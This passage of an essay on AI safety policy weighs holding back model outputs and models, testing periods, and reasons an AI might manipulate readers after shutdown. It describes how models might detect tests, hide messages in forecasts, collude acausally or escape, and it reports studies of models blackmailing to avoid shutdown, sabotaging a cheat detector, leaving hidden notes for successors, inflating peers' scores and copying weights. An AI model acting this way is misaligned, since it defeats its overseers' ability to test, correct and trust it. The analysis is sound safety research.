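The other proposal, suggested by annawang, is more explicitly about testing. A company could use a new checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights from some point in its training) only for safety testing until at least X calendar days after the company files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file by a standard procedure. If even one weight changes, so does the hash, so it identifies that exact version.

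The company saves a checkpoint, computes its hash and sends the hash to the auditor, who records the date. The company then tests the checkpoint for X days before it allows broad internal use. If anyone later doubts that the company waited, the auditor can compute the hash of the model that employees are using and look up when the company filed it. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, so the procedure doesn't create another copy that someone could steal. The filing can't show whether the tests were any good.

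X would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, for example in long tasks, in the use of memory, or when many copies work together. Ten days of testing is too short to directly observe a failure that appears only in the third week of a project.

The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered pausing training too but decided against it for two reasons. If companies had to pause training for X days each time they saved a version, they would save fewer versions for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the pause, so capabilities might jump when training resumed.

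The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It would apply only above a minimum level of capability, to exempt the many harmless models. A company that wrongly said its model was not covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage when its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. The standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the auditor's decision.

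Applied strictly, the rule also delays ordinary repairs. If testers find a fault on the ninth day and the company retrains the model to remove it, the repaired weights have a new hash and the ten-day wait starts again. Restarting the wait makes sense insofar as repairs can introduce new faults, but it also gives the company a reason to leave small faults unfixed.

The two proposals also differ in what they block. Amodei's would let Anthropic's accountants use a new model on the first day, since accounting doesn't improve future models, but annawang's would make them wait with everyone else. The broader rule is better for catching faults before anybody relies on the model, while Amodei's is better for slowing the cycle in which models improve models.

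### Leaving the check to a newer system

If the drug company's AI can hide a fault better than any current tool can find it, testing its program now may achieve little. But a system that replaces the AI in a year might find the fault in minutes. People can also study the old model's stored weights later, with methods that don't exist today.

This argument works only if the newer system is better at finding faults than the older one was at hiding them. The newer system must also report what it finds, which it may not do if the two share a flaw. The output also has to be worth keeping until then. A model that can reliably check 2,000 lines of code can perhaps write a better program from scratch, and the company could then discard the old program. Waiting for a successor makes most sense where checking the work is much easier than producing it again, as when a report rests on a year of laboratory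 measurements.

Newer models can also examine work that is already in use. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding 18,000 security issues across the company's systems. This suggests that AI can review existing software on a large scale, though the figure doesn't separate out code written by older models.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would let companies use an AI to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Companies would usually have newer models by then, so the rule would make supersession routine. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, which would let the newest models examine older ones before and during the older models' research.

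The rule delays when a model could sabotage AI research or align the next model to itself. The public would also probably get to use each model before the company used it for research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule has the most effect when progress is fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the latest one. If models improve slowly, the old model is nearly as good and the company loses little by using it, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming can accept the rule too.

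To enforce it, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether that counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with practice, but it would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. That would weaken the argument for waiting until a model is replaced, because companies might then be unable to use their newest models to check the older ones.

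The AI Futures Project also admits that limits of this kind are an imperfect substitute for measuring risk. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, it should withdraw the model, whatever the model's age. The group would therefore prefer, in the long run, that outside assessors estimate the risk and that the law limit it.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026), suggests the simpler condition that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. Under this rule, thousands of outside users would try each model before the company used it to build another. That might reveal faults that a small team of testers would miss, but it would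 expose the public to those faults first.

### How long evaluators say they need

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that its compiler produced with an AI model and spot-checked, quotes the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the same year, says that evaluations of substantially novel systems often need at least that long.

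Outside evaluators have usually had less. The list gives these periods for some well-known models:

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

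METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks evaluating it. The list includes only evaluations with a published length, so the usual practice may be better or worse.

Evaluators who have too little time can end up without any conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second version two days later. It gave no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, repeat them and correct errors in their methods.

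Twenty business days are four weeks, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is half of what the EU code recommends. Annawang's initial ten calendar days contain six to eight business days. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be more than enough by this standard. The comparison slightly understates the time available under the shorter waits, because testing can begin before the wait does. Under annawang's scheme, companies would save and test checkpoints throughout training, so evaluators could build on their earlier work when testing a new one. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have people inside Anthropic with employee-like access to its models.

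### Models that suspect a test

More time for testing is less useful if the model behaves differently during tests. A capable model may suspect that it is being evaluated. That suspicion doesn't necessarily make it behave better, but the possibility that it does makes a clean result harder to trust.

Misbehavior is much harder to catch in a model that can recognize likely tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in one real case out of ten, but never in a case it identifies as a likely test. If it identified none of 100 test cases this way, they would almost certainly expose it, since the probability that it behaves well in all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If it identified 96 of them, only the other four could expose it, and the probability that it passes all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

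A longer hold can make up for some of this. To have a 95% chance of catching the model misbehaving, the testers need 29 cases that it does not identify as possible tests. If four in every hundred cases are like that, they need about 725 in all, which they can collect with enough time and money. But this assumes that the 29 cases resemble real use in every way that matters, and they may instead be cases in which the model has little opportunity to do anything wrong.

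The difficulty will probably also grow as models become more capable, because more capable models are harder for testers to outwit. In this respect, the case for waiting until a check is done is weaker than the case for waiting until the system is switched off, which does not depend on outwitting the AI.

Tests are still useful when the model suspects it is being tested. A company that finds a serious fault during a hold has learned something important whatever the model suspected, even though a clean result may be weak evidence of safety. Many faults also don't involve concealment. A model that mistakes a toxic compound for a safe one will usually make the same mistake in a test, because it doesn't know that it is wrong. Suspicion also matters less when the company is holding a single output. The drug company's 40-page report is the same whether an inspector or a chemist reads it, although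 the AI may have expected an inspection when it wrote it.

Developers can also use checks that are harder for a model to recognize or to pass by acting well. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog would use mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) and prompts that depart from the usual exchange between a person and an assistant. If these revealed signs of misalignment, the developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behavior) and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change their plans. Monitoring would continue inside and outside the company after deployment, so faults missed by earlier checks could still be found. Each return to an earlier point requires more training and testing, and a company that has already promised a release date may be tempted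 to skip this work.

Another possible remedy is a silent trial, in which a company sends copies of its users' actual requests to the new model, stores the answers where nobody relies on them, and compares them with the older model's answers. Because the requests are real, the model is less likely to distinguish the test from real use. This should work reasonably well for questions that need a single answer, but much less well for an agent that has to send emails, run code and react to what happens next. The trial is silent only if the agent's actions have no effect, which the agent may notice.

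## The case against relying on delay

Unless people discard a held output, someone eventually reads the text or runs the code. Critics of delay think that this step, or what happens elsewhere during the wait, matters more than the wait itself. Most of them were not writing about held outputs, so their arguments may apply only in part.

### A dangerous message stays dangerous

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, asked whether people could safely examine a message from an extraterrestrial civilisation. The sender would be light years away and perhaps extinct by the time anyone read the message, which makes the case comparable to reading an AI's outputs after it has been switched off.

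Some messages would be fairly easy to handle. A threat to blow up the sun could cause panic, true or not, but only through its meaning. If a picture were sent as black and white pixels, people could work out the format, print it and study it on paper. Hippke and Learned worry more about long technical messages, full of diagrams, equations and algorithms that nobody could work through by hand. If the sender has compressed the message, unpacking it means running billions of instructions that also come from the sender. Even TeX, a system for typesetting formulas, is a full programming language, so a document that looks like mathematics can carry a virus.

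Hippke and Learned imagine opening the message, as a precaution, on an isolated computer on the moon, with fusion bombs that its keepers can set off remotely. The message contains an AI that offers to answer questions. The keepers have to talk to it, since otherwise there would be no point in running it. It offers them a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, and once they have accepted one trade, it is hard to say where trading should stop. It offers a guard a cure for his dying daughter. News leaks out, and a movement forms to set the AI free. Hippke and Learned conclude that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will get out eventually, and that people who want no risk at all must destroy the message unread.

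That conclusion assumes that the yearly chance of escape doesn't fall too quickly. If the chance is p every year, the chance that the AI is still confined after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, this falls to 37% after one century and 5% after three centuries. But if the keepers improve their precautions so that the risk halves every year, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk never reaches 2%, however long they continue, compared with 1% if they wipe the computer after one year.

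Much of the rest depends on how little anyone would know about the aliens. The drug company knows what its AI was asked, and its developer knows what the AI was trained on. The company can insist on plain text with no compression. It can also ask the same question a hundred times in different words, mix in questions whose answers it already knows, and compare the results. These checks are impossible with a single signal from an unknown sender. The company can also delete the output, whereas a signal that keeps arriving will reach amateurs with their own telescopes. The company still wouldn't know what the AI is trying to achieve, but it would know much more about the AI than anyone would know about the aliens.

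Halting the AI before anyone reads its output also prevents the bargaining, because every step requires an AI that can reply. Bargaining becomes possible again if the output itself contains an AI. A 2,000-line scoring program could include a small neural network, but such a network could hardly bargain with a guard. When an AI company asks its model to help build the next model, however, the output is another AI, and halting the old model does not stop the new one.

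Hippke and Learned would open the message. They judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read it. They show that no procedure removes all the risk, but a company can accept that and still hope that a month of testing will cut its share of faulty programs from 10% to 2%. Their example counts more strongly against the idea that an absent author is harmless. An alien civilisation might care about what happens on Earth long after it sends its message, and a manipulative message would work just as well if the civilisation had since died out. Similarly, switching an AI off before reading its report makes the report safer only if the AI, while writing, did not care what its readers would do later.

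### Safe outputs may be too limited to matter

A cautious company could respond by accepting only outputs that it can check completely. Mathematical proofs are the best candidates. People choose a statement, the AI writes a proof, and a trusted program checks every step. Nobody has to trust the AI or even read the proof, and the company holds the proof only until the check is finished.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that limiting an AI to producing proofs would help much. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask what such an AI could prove that would stop the next AI from acquiring a biological laboratory and ruining the future. Some people have told them that a worldwide regime should forbid any AI that does more than send proofs to a checker. Yudkowsky and Soares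 agree that this could perhaps work, but say that all of the safety would then come from the regime rather than the AI.

Some people argue that somebody is bound to think of an important statement to prove. If so, finding that statement is the hard part, and it still has to be done. "I am safe to use" won't work, because it is an English sentence and has no mathematical proof. Anyone who could define safety for such a system with mathematical precision would know so much about intelligence that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof.

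They call this pattern of argument a "shell game". People assess the danger by picturing an AI that can only write proofs, but they assess the benefit by picturing a proof that changes the world, without saying what it proves.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a harmless-looking task can require a dangerous system. Senior figures in AI once suggested to them that a very persuasive AI could convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development, and that this would be safe because the AI would only talk. But to be that persuasive, the AI would need to model people in detail and plan around their reactions, and it could use the same abilities for anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI trained to drive red cars will also drive blue ones. Holding back the system's outputs does not change what it is able to do.

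Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The proof is a great achievement, but it doesn't help anyone control an AI. According to Mills's sources, the advances in reasoning behind such results have also made the companies' internal models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests.

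Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that finding a domain narrow enough to check and important enough to save the world would greatly improve humanity's chances. They haven't found one, and they suspect this is not a coincidence. Computers surpassed people at chess in the 1990s with little effect on the economy, and people came to expect a large effect only after ChatGPT, a far more general system.

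Most holds have a more modest purpose, though. The drug company wants to know which compounds damage liver cells. It can check the answers in a laboratory, and they are useful even if they don't reduce the risk from other people's AIs. Many possible outputs also fall between a theorem and a blueprint for nanobots. For example, a checker can confirm that a program meets a precise specification, and software verified this way might help an AI company protect its models from theft.

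This reply works less well as the stakes rise. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could reliably tell whether an AI's designs for radically new technologies were safe to build, and holding back such a design helps little if nobody can judge it when the hold ends. They are also right that one company's careful checking does not protect anyone from a competitor that doesn't check. A hold can therefore make a particular use of AI safer without making the world much safer from AI, and its supporters should say which they are promising.

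### Keeping a model from the public leaves it inside the company

When a company holds back a whole model from the public, its own staff usually go on using it. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued in July 2026 that such holds may do more harm than good.

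Lifland describes an AI takeover as a loop with two steps. First, a company uses a new AI internally for research, and that AI helps build a more capable one. Second, the company releases the more capable AI to the public. If that AI can take over and wants to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for research and the loop starts again.

Testing a model just before its public release may be too late, even though the catastrophe comes after the release. The goals of the released AI depend on the AI that built it, and by the time a model capable of takeover is ready for release, people may be unable to stop it. The model may appear safe in every test, outmaneuver the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company. Competition will add to the pressure to release it.

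In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI development might go, an AI that has fully automated its company's research builds a misaligned successor in late 2027. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after pre-release testing could have helped.

Lifland also argues that delay gives people outside the company less time to understand what AI can do and respond to it. It keeps them from using the best models for safety research or for coordinating with one another, and concentrates power among the few who can. He thinks giving selected partners early access brings only a small part of the benefits of wider access.

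He concedes that misuse complicates this. Holding back the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, probably reduces the danger in the short term. He finds the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because public use shows people the risks and lets more defenders prepare. Beyond that, he thinks delay is likely to be harmful, though he doesn't consider this conclusive. He allows that the best policy against misuse might be to keep public models well behind the best ones, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. That would take discipline and a lot of money, and if public models later jumped forward, society might be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.

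Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of early release may be that it speeds up rivals, who can use a public model in their own AI research or train their models on its answers. He guesses that the benefits outweigh this, but he is far from confident.

METR had made a related argument in January 2025, that testing powerful AI just before release is necessary but insufficient. It said such testing suits cars and toys, where most of the risk falls on the customer. It compared powerful AI instead with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work. It also observed that training is harder to undo than release, because taking a model off the market doesn't reduce the risk of theft. METR called for earlier tests, better forecasts of models' capabilities, closer monitoring inside companies and more openness about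 unreleased models.

There are commercial reasons to expect the gap to grow. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to cut back on public releases for competitive gain, and thought that some systems might only ever be used inside the company. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, later wrote that the Astra model was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available, and that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). This is one employee's impression, and employees have reason to praise their product, but it shows that at least some insiders value the head start.

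Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Release first, research later

Lifland's remedy is to release models publicly before using them for AI research, at least when they can almost or fully automate that research. Brinton similarly proposes that companies do AI research only with publicly released models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would add a public release requirement to the waiting period that Amodei proposed. Patel's (2026) amendment, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a model from helping to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

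Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. He compares a company that disagrees to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates this as a rule that a company should take the smaller risk with a model before the larger one.

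Patel claims that any problem a company must solve before releasing a model to the public is one it must also solve before letting the model build its successor. This seems true of misalignment. If monitors can't catch a model helping a stranger make a weapon, they probably can't catch it tampering with its successor's training data either. The claim seems less true of misuse. A model that is honest and loyal but easy to trick would be fairly safe to give to a hundred vetted researchers, even though it would be dangerous to release to millions of strangers.

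Patel's exceptions also weaken the test. He would let companies take time to add safeguards before release, and he thinks it might be sensible for the public version to refuse frontier AI research so that foreign rivals can't use it for theirs. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable, its more restricted public counterpart, was available. Ninety days of public use would then reveal little about how Mythos behaves when somebody asks it to train a new model, because the public would be using Fable.

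Two other proposals would narrow the gap without any waiting. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard's suggestion that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may. Howard, who doesn't want to slow AI down, says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* (2026) proposes requiring any company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at competing companies. An AI that is good at AI research would then give its maker no advantage, so companies would have less reason to build one. The essay admits that this would probably speed up progress at first by bringing lagging companies back into the race. A company might also give its rivals a weakened version or charge them an absurd price.

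Supporters of delay can answer Lifland more simply by proposing that companies hold the model back from internal use too. The waits that Amodei and annawang propose do this, and Lifland exempts such waits from his objection. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he welcomes Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days but wants a longer one. He estimates that Amodei's would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay full automation by about two weeks if companies observed it throughout.

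His objection therefore counts against holds that make the public wait but not the company. It has little bearing on a single report that a drug company keeps in a folder until the AI has halted.

### Where the three positions part

People who would switch the AI off before releasing its outputs, people who would wait for a check, and people who would rely on neither can agree about most of this. They disagree on five questions.

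- Does an AI's reason to manipulate people end when it is switched off? If the AI still cares about what happens later, its report is more like the message from space.
- Does the reader's situation matter? Someone with a finished document, plenty of time and colleagues to consult may be much harder to mislead than someone in a live conversation. Or a well-aimed text may manage perfectly well alone.
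- Do hidden faults surface in time? Some may show up within a month of testing, and others only after people have come to rely on the output.
- Do defenders use the time? Lifland's concession about near-term misuse assumes that they get something done while the public waits. If they don't, the attackers just start later.
- Is the wait worth its cost? A month's delay to a drug report costs the company a month, and perhaps some patients more than that. A month's delay to a frontier model may also let a less careful competitor get ahead, or give everyone a month they badly need.

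## Does a reason to manipulate end when the system is switched off?

An AI that wants only reward has nothing to gain from its readers once its reward is final and the system is off, but one that wants something to happen in the world may still have a lot to gain. Similarly, someone drafting a will chooses the words carefully despite expecting to be dead when the family reads it.

Suppose the drug company's AI could write an honest report, which earns a reward of 0.9, or a slanted one, which earns 0.5. The slant raises the chance that the company later puts the same AI in charge of a laboratory from 1% to 11%. Let w be the value that the AI places on running the laboratory, on a scale where a perfect reward for the report is worth 1. If the company halts the AI before anyone reads the report, the options are worth this much to it:

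| What the AI values | Honest report | Slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reward and the laboratory | 0.9 + 0.01w | 0.5 + 0.11w |

An AI that values only its reward writes the honest report, because halting removes the chance that the laboratory would bring it more reward before the episode ends. In the second row, the AI wants the laboratory for its own sake, so it slants the report whenever w is above 4, whether or not it will be off when the chemists read it.

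A much weaker interest in the laboratory is enough to make slanting worthwhile if the company uses a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only in the rare cases where nobody reads the answer. If the draw erases one report in a hundred, slanting lowers the AI's expected reward by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. The chemists read the other 99, so the slant still adds almost ten percentage points to the AI's chance of getting the laboratory. Slanting is therefore worthwhile for the AI whenever w is above about 0.04. The design protects well against an AI that wants only reward, but poorly against one with even a slight interest in what comes later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AIs that mainly want to do well in training, raises the similar worry that a small long-term ambition could lead such an AI to undermine later safety measures, because it may lose hardly any reward by doing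 so.

### How far a concern for reward can reach

An AI that wants only reward might still count reward over a longer period than its designers intended. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, which need not match a single conversation or run. For example, a developer might give one score to the work from many runs. If the drug company's AI treats its whole time at the company as one episode, halting it on Friday doesn't end the episode.

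An AI might also want reward for other copies of itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers an AI that tries to raise the reward of every model sharing its weights. Halting one run removes little of what such an AI wants, so its report could still steer the company towards giving the model easier work or leaving a flaw in the scoring unfixed.

Developers train models on text that usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one being. Some companies then train the model to have a consistent character. A model that starts to pursue reward after this training may take "my reward" to mean the reward of all its copies.

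Later training can work against a model's concern for all its copies, but only if episodes affect one another. Some developers have tried rewarding a model, in a separate episode, for confessing how it cheated on a task. A model with this concern might not confess, so that the developers don't close the loophole, and would lose reward as a result. Over time, training would weaken the concern or teach the model to hide it. Most current training keeps episodes apart, though, so it may not have either effect.

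The essay's main author guesses that a near-future model that seeks reward has a 55% chance of caring only about the current episode, a 25% chance of having a wider goal that it protects from training, and a 20% chance of having a wider goal that it doesn't protect. These are one person's tentative numbers, and they apply only to models that seek reward. Still, the combined 45% chance of a wider goal is a high chance of failure for the central assumption of a safety argument.

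Oracles trained only to predict have the same problem. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers in an AI safety training programme, consider an oracle that learns from historical data, which its predictions could not have affected. It might learn to make each prediction as accurate as possible. It might instead learn to maximise its total accuracy over all its predictions, which would give it a reason to get people to ask many easy questions. Or it might learn to minimise its total error, which would give it a reason to stop people asking questions at all. All three oracles give the same answers in training, so developers can't tell from the training data which one they have. Rubi and Johannes think training may well usually produce the first, harmless kind, but they knew of no way to guarantee or test for it.

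An AI might want to remain the system that people use, instead of wanting reward. Redwood Research thinks such a motive could survive training especially well, since developers keep the models that look good to them. For this AI, the most important moment comes after the halt, when the chemists read its report and decide whether to use it again.

### Payment from an AI that does not exist yet

Even an oracle that cares only about its current score might help a later AI, if the later AI could change that score. Suppose a counterfactual oracle forecasts a company's profit two days ahead, and a hostile AI is going to seize power tomorrow. If the draw has erased the forecast, the hostile AI can look it up in storage and manipulate the company so that its profit matches the forecast exactly, which gives the oracle a perfect score. In return, the hostile AI wants any forecast that people do read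 to contain a message that leads them to build the hostile AI sooner.

The oracle and the hostile AI never communicate. The oracle only has to predict that the hostile AI will check what it wrote and reward it accordingly. It writes the message because it expects that reward, whereas in the message chain that came up in Armstrong's contest, the oracle passed on a hostile message merely by predicting accurately.

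Including the message may barely worsen the oracle's score. If the best forecast is 6, writing 6.0037 adds 0.0037², or about 0.000014, to the expected squared error. If the profit varies unpredictably with a variance of 1, a hostile AI that makes the forecast come true reduces that error by about 1. The oracle therefore gains from the deal if it estimates more than about a 1 in 70,000 chance that a hostile AI will do so. Four digits are too few to hold much of a plan, though several thousand forecasts might be enough.

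This works only if both the oracle and the hostile AI have some unusual beliefs. The oracle must expect a hostile AI to appear before its forecast is due, even if nobody has read the forecast, and to have enough power by then to control the outcome. If the forecast concerns liver-cell tests that finish on Friday, the AI would have to take over before Friday. The oracle must also expect a reward for the message and none for an honest answer. The hostile AI must be willing to reward help it didn't receive, because nobody read the message in the world where it gives the reward. Decision theorists call this kind of problem counterfactual mugging, and they disagree about whether a rational agent would give the reward.

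This deal can only speed up the arrival of a hostile AI that was already coming, but two oracles could collude without one. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles with separate random draws, and each oracle hides in its answer a plan for an AI that would give the other a perfect score. When the draw erases one firm's answer, people will almost certainly still read the other's. If they follow the plan, the new AI rewards the oracle whose answer was erased. Each oracle gives up no reward by helping, and it receives help when its own answer is erased, which is the only time it can earn a reward.

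An oracle that considers only the effects of its own answer would prefer to receive this favour without returning it. It would still return it if it expected the new AI to reward only oracles that had done so. Another oracle might reason that a similar system will probably make the same choice, so its own choice is evidence of the other's. Cooperation on this basis is called acausal, because neither choice causes the other. Rubi and Johannes warn that such cooperation can undo the benefit of an oracle's caring only about the current question. The oracle might give a slightly worse answer because doing so is evidence that all its copies are helping one another. In training, where it could not make such deals, it could behave exactly like an oracle that never would.

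Designers could limit forecasts to a few minutes ahead, which would leave almost no time for a takeover. They could also score an oracle only when the draw has erased the answers of every oracle whose forecasts overlap with its own, though they would need to know about all the others, including their rivals'. A third option is to have the oracle first predict what other systems will do on the assumption that its own answer is blank, and then choose its answer with those predictions fixed. Other systems would then gain nothing by offering it a deal. But an oracle with this rule would have a reason to leave the rule out of any successor it designed, and Rubi and Johannes write that nobody knows how to train an oracle to ignore both kinds of influence.

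Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a simpler version. Whoever ends up in power could easily reward past AIs that helped them, so an AI might act for the future winner's benefit without any message or agreement. The essay describes this as plausible but quite uncertain. The AI's behavior would then depend on whether it expects its developers to stay in control. Redwood suggests making their continued control look likely to the AI. For AIs that monitor other AIs, it suggests deleting the records of their runs so that nobody can later use them to reward those runs. The drug company could similarly keep the report and delete the AI's working notes, but the people checking the report would often want to see those notes.

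These deals seem a remote risk for a single report from a present-day model. They matter more for the claim that the counterfactual design would be safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, since it might work out such deals on its own.

### Before the halt and after a restart

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answer. But the drug company's AI works for a week before it is halted. If it can reach other computers during that week, it could copy its weights or change the scoring system, and halting the original on Friday would be too late. It doesn't need long-term goals to have a motive for this. An AI that expects another day's work to improve its score has a reason to resist being halted a day early, so it should be halted only when no further work could raise the reward.

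*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls experiments from the year before in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Those scenarios were artificial, but Claude models also broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The break-ins show that a developer can be wrong about whether a running system can reach the outside world, but they don't show that the models wanted to survive or to affect later events.

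The company can restart the system after the halt because the weights are stored. An AI that cares only about the current episode has no reason to seek a restart, because reward in the new episode doesn't count for it. But an AI that cares about its other copies, or about being used, may write its report to bring about a restart, so the company has reason to scrutinize any recommendation that the same AI do more work.

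Deleting the weights would make it impossible to restart the old model, and so to reward it through further training. But an AI that cares about the wider world could still slant its report to influence what happens after its deletion, as people do with wills. Deletion would also prevent people from studying the old model later, and it is seldom realistic when other customers are using the model. In that case, the drug company can halt only its own run, and a model that cares about all its copies would still have many running.

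### What experiments on real models have found

The most direct evidence about reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Its starting point is that a model that seeks to please its grader (whatever scores its work) and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave alike when the grader rewards what they intend. The researchers told the two apart by changing what the model believed.

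Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then took a test in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without the tool.

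The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training for capability, with no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed that graders reward finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed that they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Each rate comes from about 300 trials. The gap also grew in a second honesty test and, on average, across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

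The team checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes three models the team had trained to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured. In another check, training a model to cheat on coding tests raised its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points.

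These results are partly encouraging for the shutdown argument, because they suggest that reward motivates some models, and that is the motive the argument addresses. But the method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The invented documents also didn't vary how long the reward would last or which copies would receive it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* holds that current models mostly want to please the grader with no further aim. If so, the shutdown argument still depends heavily on whom they regard as the grader. A model that regards the chemist as its grader may write to please the chemist, even if the company has halted it and will never score it.

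Some evidence suggests that a model's goals can extend beyond the current episode. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real coding exercises. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage research, among other things. It once wrote deliberately weak instructions for a program meant to detect cheating. Nobody was going to use that program on the task at hand, so the sabotage could not have raised the model's current reward. Meinke, one of the researchers in the Apollo study, takes this as mild evidence that the model was trying to make things easier for future copies of itself.

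That reading may be right, but the model may instead have come to think of itself as a generally bad character. The researchers also trained a version that was told cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour went away. If a wish for future reward had caused the sabotage, one might expect a model that still cheated to keep sabotaging. The bad-character explanation would be worse for the shutdown argument, because such a character could have many reasons to mislead a reader.

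Models have also written messages for their successors. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, described Apollo Research's tests of an early version. In some of them, the model left hidden notes for future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. Anthropic thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and Apollo advised against releasing that version. The tests were designed to bring out such behaviour, so they can't show how often it would occur in ordinary work. But a note to a future instance serves its purpose only after the run ends, and the shutdown argument depends on an AI having no reason to write such an output.

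*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments on eight other models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which acted to protect themselves and their peers. In one scenario, described in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), a fictional company called OpenBrain tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated the scores of weak peers to keep those peers from being shut down, and some copied a peer's weights to another server. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention protecting peers.

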